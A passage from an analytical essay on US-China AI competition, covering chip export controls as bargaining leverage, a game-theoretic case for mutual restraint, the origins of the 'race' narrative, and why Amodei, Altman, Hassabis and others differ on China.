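Amadori and colleagues place Aschenbrenner's plan within what they call the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. They contrast it with the extinction doctrine, which holds that people will lose control of superintelligent AI no matter who builds it. Amodei and Altman take both dangers seriously, which puts them in a difficult position because a lead is useful in bargaining only if the leader can control what it has built. The timing of Aschenbrenner's plan is also a problem, because a government that expects an ultimatum after it has lost has a reason to act before then.

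Lizzi Lee asked in ABC News what cooperation means while Washington restricts China's access to compute. Her question is a good test of this argument, but it is hard to answer because the effect of the chip controls depends on whether an agreement would end them. If the controls would stay in place and do China the same harm whether or not it signed, they give it no reason to sign. If they would end when China signed, they make an agreement more attractive by the full amount of that harm.

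This is a simplification, because controls that slow Chinese AI may also change how Beijing values the agreement itself. But it identifies a real inconsistency in claiming that controls give the United States bargaining power while refusing to bargain with them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". Amodei appears to agree. Their position makes sense if the controls are meant to keep China behind, but then its supporters need another reason for China to agree to anything.

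*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using the controls as leverage. It argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development and give up the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. Washington would need to convince Beijing that it could carry out the threat and that it would drop the threat if China complied. Many American politicians would find that promise harder to make than the threat.

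The Trump administration has bargained with chips, but mainly over trade. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts Biden's policy of seeking as wide a lead as possible with Trump's reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip, which officials presented as a negotiating tool. Rhodium also reads the reversal as a tacit admission that Chinese pressure works, including licences for critical raw materials and antitrust investigations. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complains that a later deal gave China access to AI chips for very little in return, and that China did not even want them.

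If that is true, C is small for the chips that Washington is now willing to sell, and it will shrink further as Chinese chipmakers improve. The leverage is probably greater for the best chips and for chipmaking machines, but supporters of the controls least want to trade those. A smaller concession might be to remove some Chinese companies from the trade blacklist, as Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference suggested.

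Pressure could also make an agreement less likely. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China would look for leverage of its own, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said the United States had to choose between making deals with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, but that something in between was the most likely outcome. A middle course could easily weaken the threat without offering anything credible in return. The new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which gave Beijing no reason to think the controls were negotiable.

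### Agreeing on shared dangers

The third argument requires less of either side, because rivals can agree on a danger that threatens both without settling anything else. Altman's proposal for joint oversight and Hassabis's wish for minimum standards both rest on this argument.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine it with a simple game. People who think their country must race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a score and then change two of the scores:

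| Outcome for a country | Score if racing makes sense | Their revised score |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

They lower the score for a two-sided race because racing makes loss of control, misuse and nuclear war more likely, which would harm the winner too. They lower the score for racing alone because the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, since a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres first. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back.

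Even with the revised scores, restraint is not the better choice for a country that cannot influence its rival, because racing does just as well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic because holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

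The scores can be used to estimate how large this influence would have to be. Suppose China holds back with probability p if the United States races, and with probability q if the United States holds back too. American restraint then scores 3q on average, and racing scores 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. If p is 25%, restraint is better only when q is above 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the scores beyond their order, so this threshold is only illustrative. They also note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint. Bessent and Altman disagree about q. Bessent said that China would not pause, while Altman thinks that both governments' fears could lead them to an agreement.

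Some useful cooperation would not require either country to slow down. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country benefits when its rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share good alignment methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The comparison is imperfect because some alignment methods also make AI more useful, whereas a lock does not make a missile more powerful. But the example shows that a government can help a rival with safety while still competing with it.

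Just before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on AI's worst risks. The incident channel and the statement on military decisions fit that forecast. However, both allow unrestrained competition, so neither would give safety researchers the extra time Amodei wants.

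### Who built the race story

Whether China would hold back depends partly on whether it is racing at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

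One of his co-authors set out much of the evidence in Transformer, a publication about AI. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began to cite this ambition when they wanted something from Washington:

- In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
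- Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Both won large defence contracts in the same period.
- In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

Transformer also describes how the idea reached the government through people who worried about AI's risks. Think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped shape Biden's chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, who now defends those controls for Anthropic, worked on them as an official. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes a similar change, in which early concern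 about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. American policy then combined faster development at home with efforts to slow China down.

China's government does not appear to be leading an effort to build AGI. Its main plan for using AI across the economy, known as AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the state planning commission compares AI with steam power and electricity. Beijing has also not concentrated the country's compute in one project, which a state-led effort to build AGI would probably require. Several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their US rivals. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer.

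Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects its three promises, arguing that leads do not last, good rules often help innovation, and AI without safeguards makes everyone less secure. He organises the dangers of AI without safeguards using a framework of near, medium and long-term risks that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023.

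Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, which may not be a reliable guide to AI. His argument describes OpenAI's and Google's lobbying better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic has described AI as a race with China while asking for more regulation. But companies do not control how politicians use their arguments. If Amodei persuades a senator that a Chinese lead would be disastrous, the senator may vote against the safety rules Amodei wants.

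Describing AI development as a race can also weaken people in China who agree with the safety warnings. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

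The strongest reply is that Chinese capability and state ambition are real, regardless of who first called the contest a race. Jin and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about the chip controls, describe China's rise in AI as a broad national effort that combines state-backed industrial policy with leading companies, a large scientific workforce and a huge domestic market. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, also calls China's approach state-led (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Helberg has advised the chief executive of Palantir, which benefits from the rivalry, but Jin and colleagues have no such stake. In remarks for the Hudson Institute, David Feith argued that AI will drive economic growth and military affairs, and that Anthropic's Mythos had shown what frontier models can do in cyberattacks and defence.

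This reply refutes the claim that the rivalry is imaginary, but not Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding, which is about a race to superintelligence and permanent dominance. A government that treats AI like electricity may still sponsor hackers and buy drones, and its companies may still build a model as dangerous as Mythos without aiming for superintelligence. The United States then has good reason to protect its networks and perhaps to restrict chips, but less reason to assume that every month of delay brings China closer to permanent dominance. Still, official plans are imperfect evidence of intentions, since a government could keep its most ambitious project secret, and Chinese leaders may change their minds as AI improves.

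### Why the companies disagree

Commercial interest explains some positions well. In 2016, when Facebook was trying to get into China, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt aimed at the Chinese government. Two years later, testifying to senators after a privacy scandal, he warned that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. But commercial interest does not explain why Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers, or why Amodei opposed a ban on the Chinese open models that compete with Anthropic's.

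A company's place in the chip market also affects its position. Nvidia, which sells chips, has called the export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Microsoft, which buys chips, backed a bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI, which both need enormous amounts of compute, asked the White House in 2025 to change the same export rule in opposite directions.

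OpenAI's submission that March is the clearest example of a company writing for a political audience. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Two years earlier, Altman had praised Chinese researchers to an audience in Beijing. In September 2026, when Altman was talking about a Nobel Peace Prize for Trump and Xi, Stan reported that he was expected at the White House dinner for Xi.

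Anthropic is an exception to this pattern because it kept its position on chips when the administration changed. Its views had matched the Biden administration's. After Trump took office in January 2025, his adviser on AI, David Sacks, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Anthropic kept asking for tighter controls, but the administration approved H200 sales to China.

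Under two presidents, Amodei has kept to the main idea of his 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies, which is some of the best evidence of sincere belief. When he changed his mind about slowing down, he pointed to events that outsiders could check, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Altman's reported appeal to intelligence officials in 2017 is harder to explain as sincere belief, at least if the official who called it a sales pitch was right. But one official's judgement does not prove what Altman thought, and he may have believed a rumour that also helped him ask for money.

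Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all say they fear AI, so sincere fear alone cannot explain their disagreement over China. They differ more in what they believe about governments. Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party would be the most dangerous owner of powerful AI, so he is willing to make negotiation harder to keep it behind. Altman puts more weight on each country's fear of the other, and Hassabis on how little the West could achieve by slowing down alone. Business interests and political audiences then affect which of these beliefs a company promotes in Washington and which its chief executive raises only in interviews.
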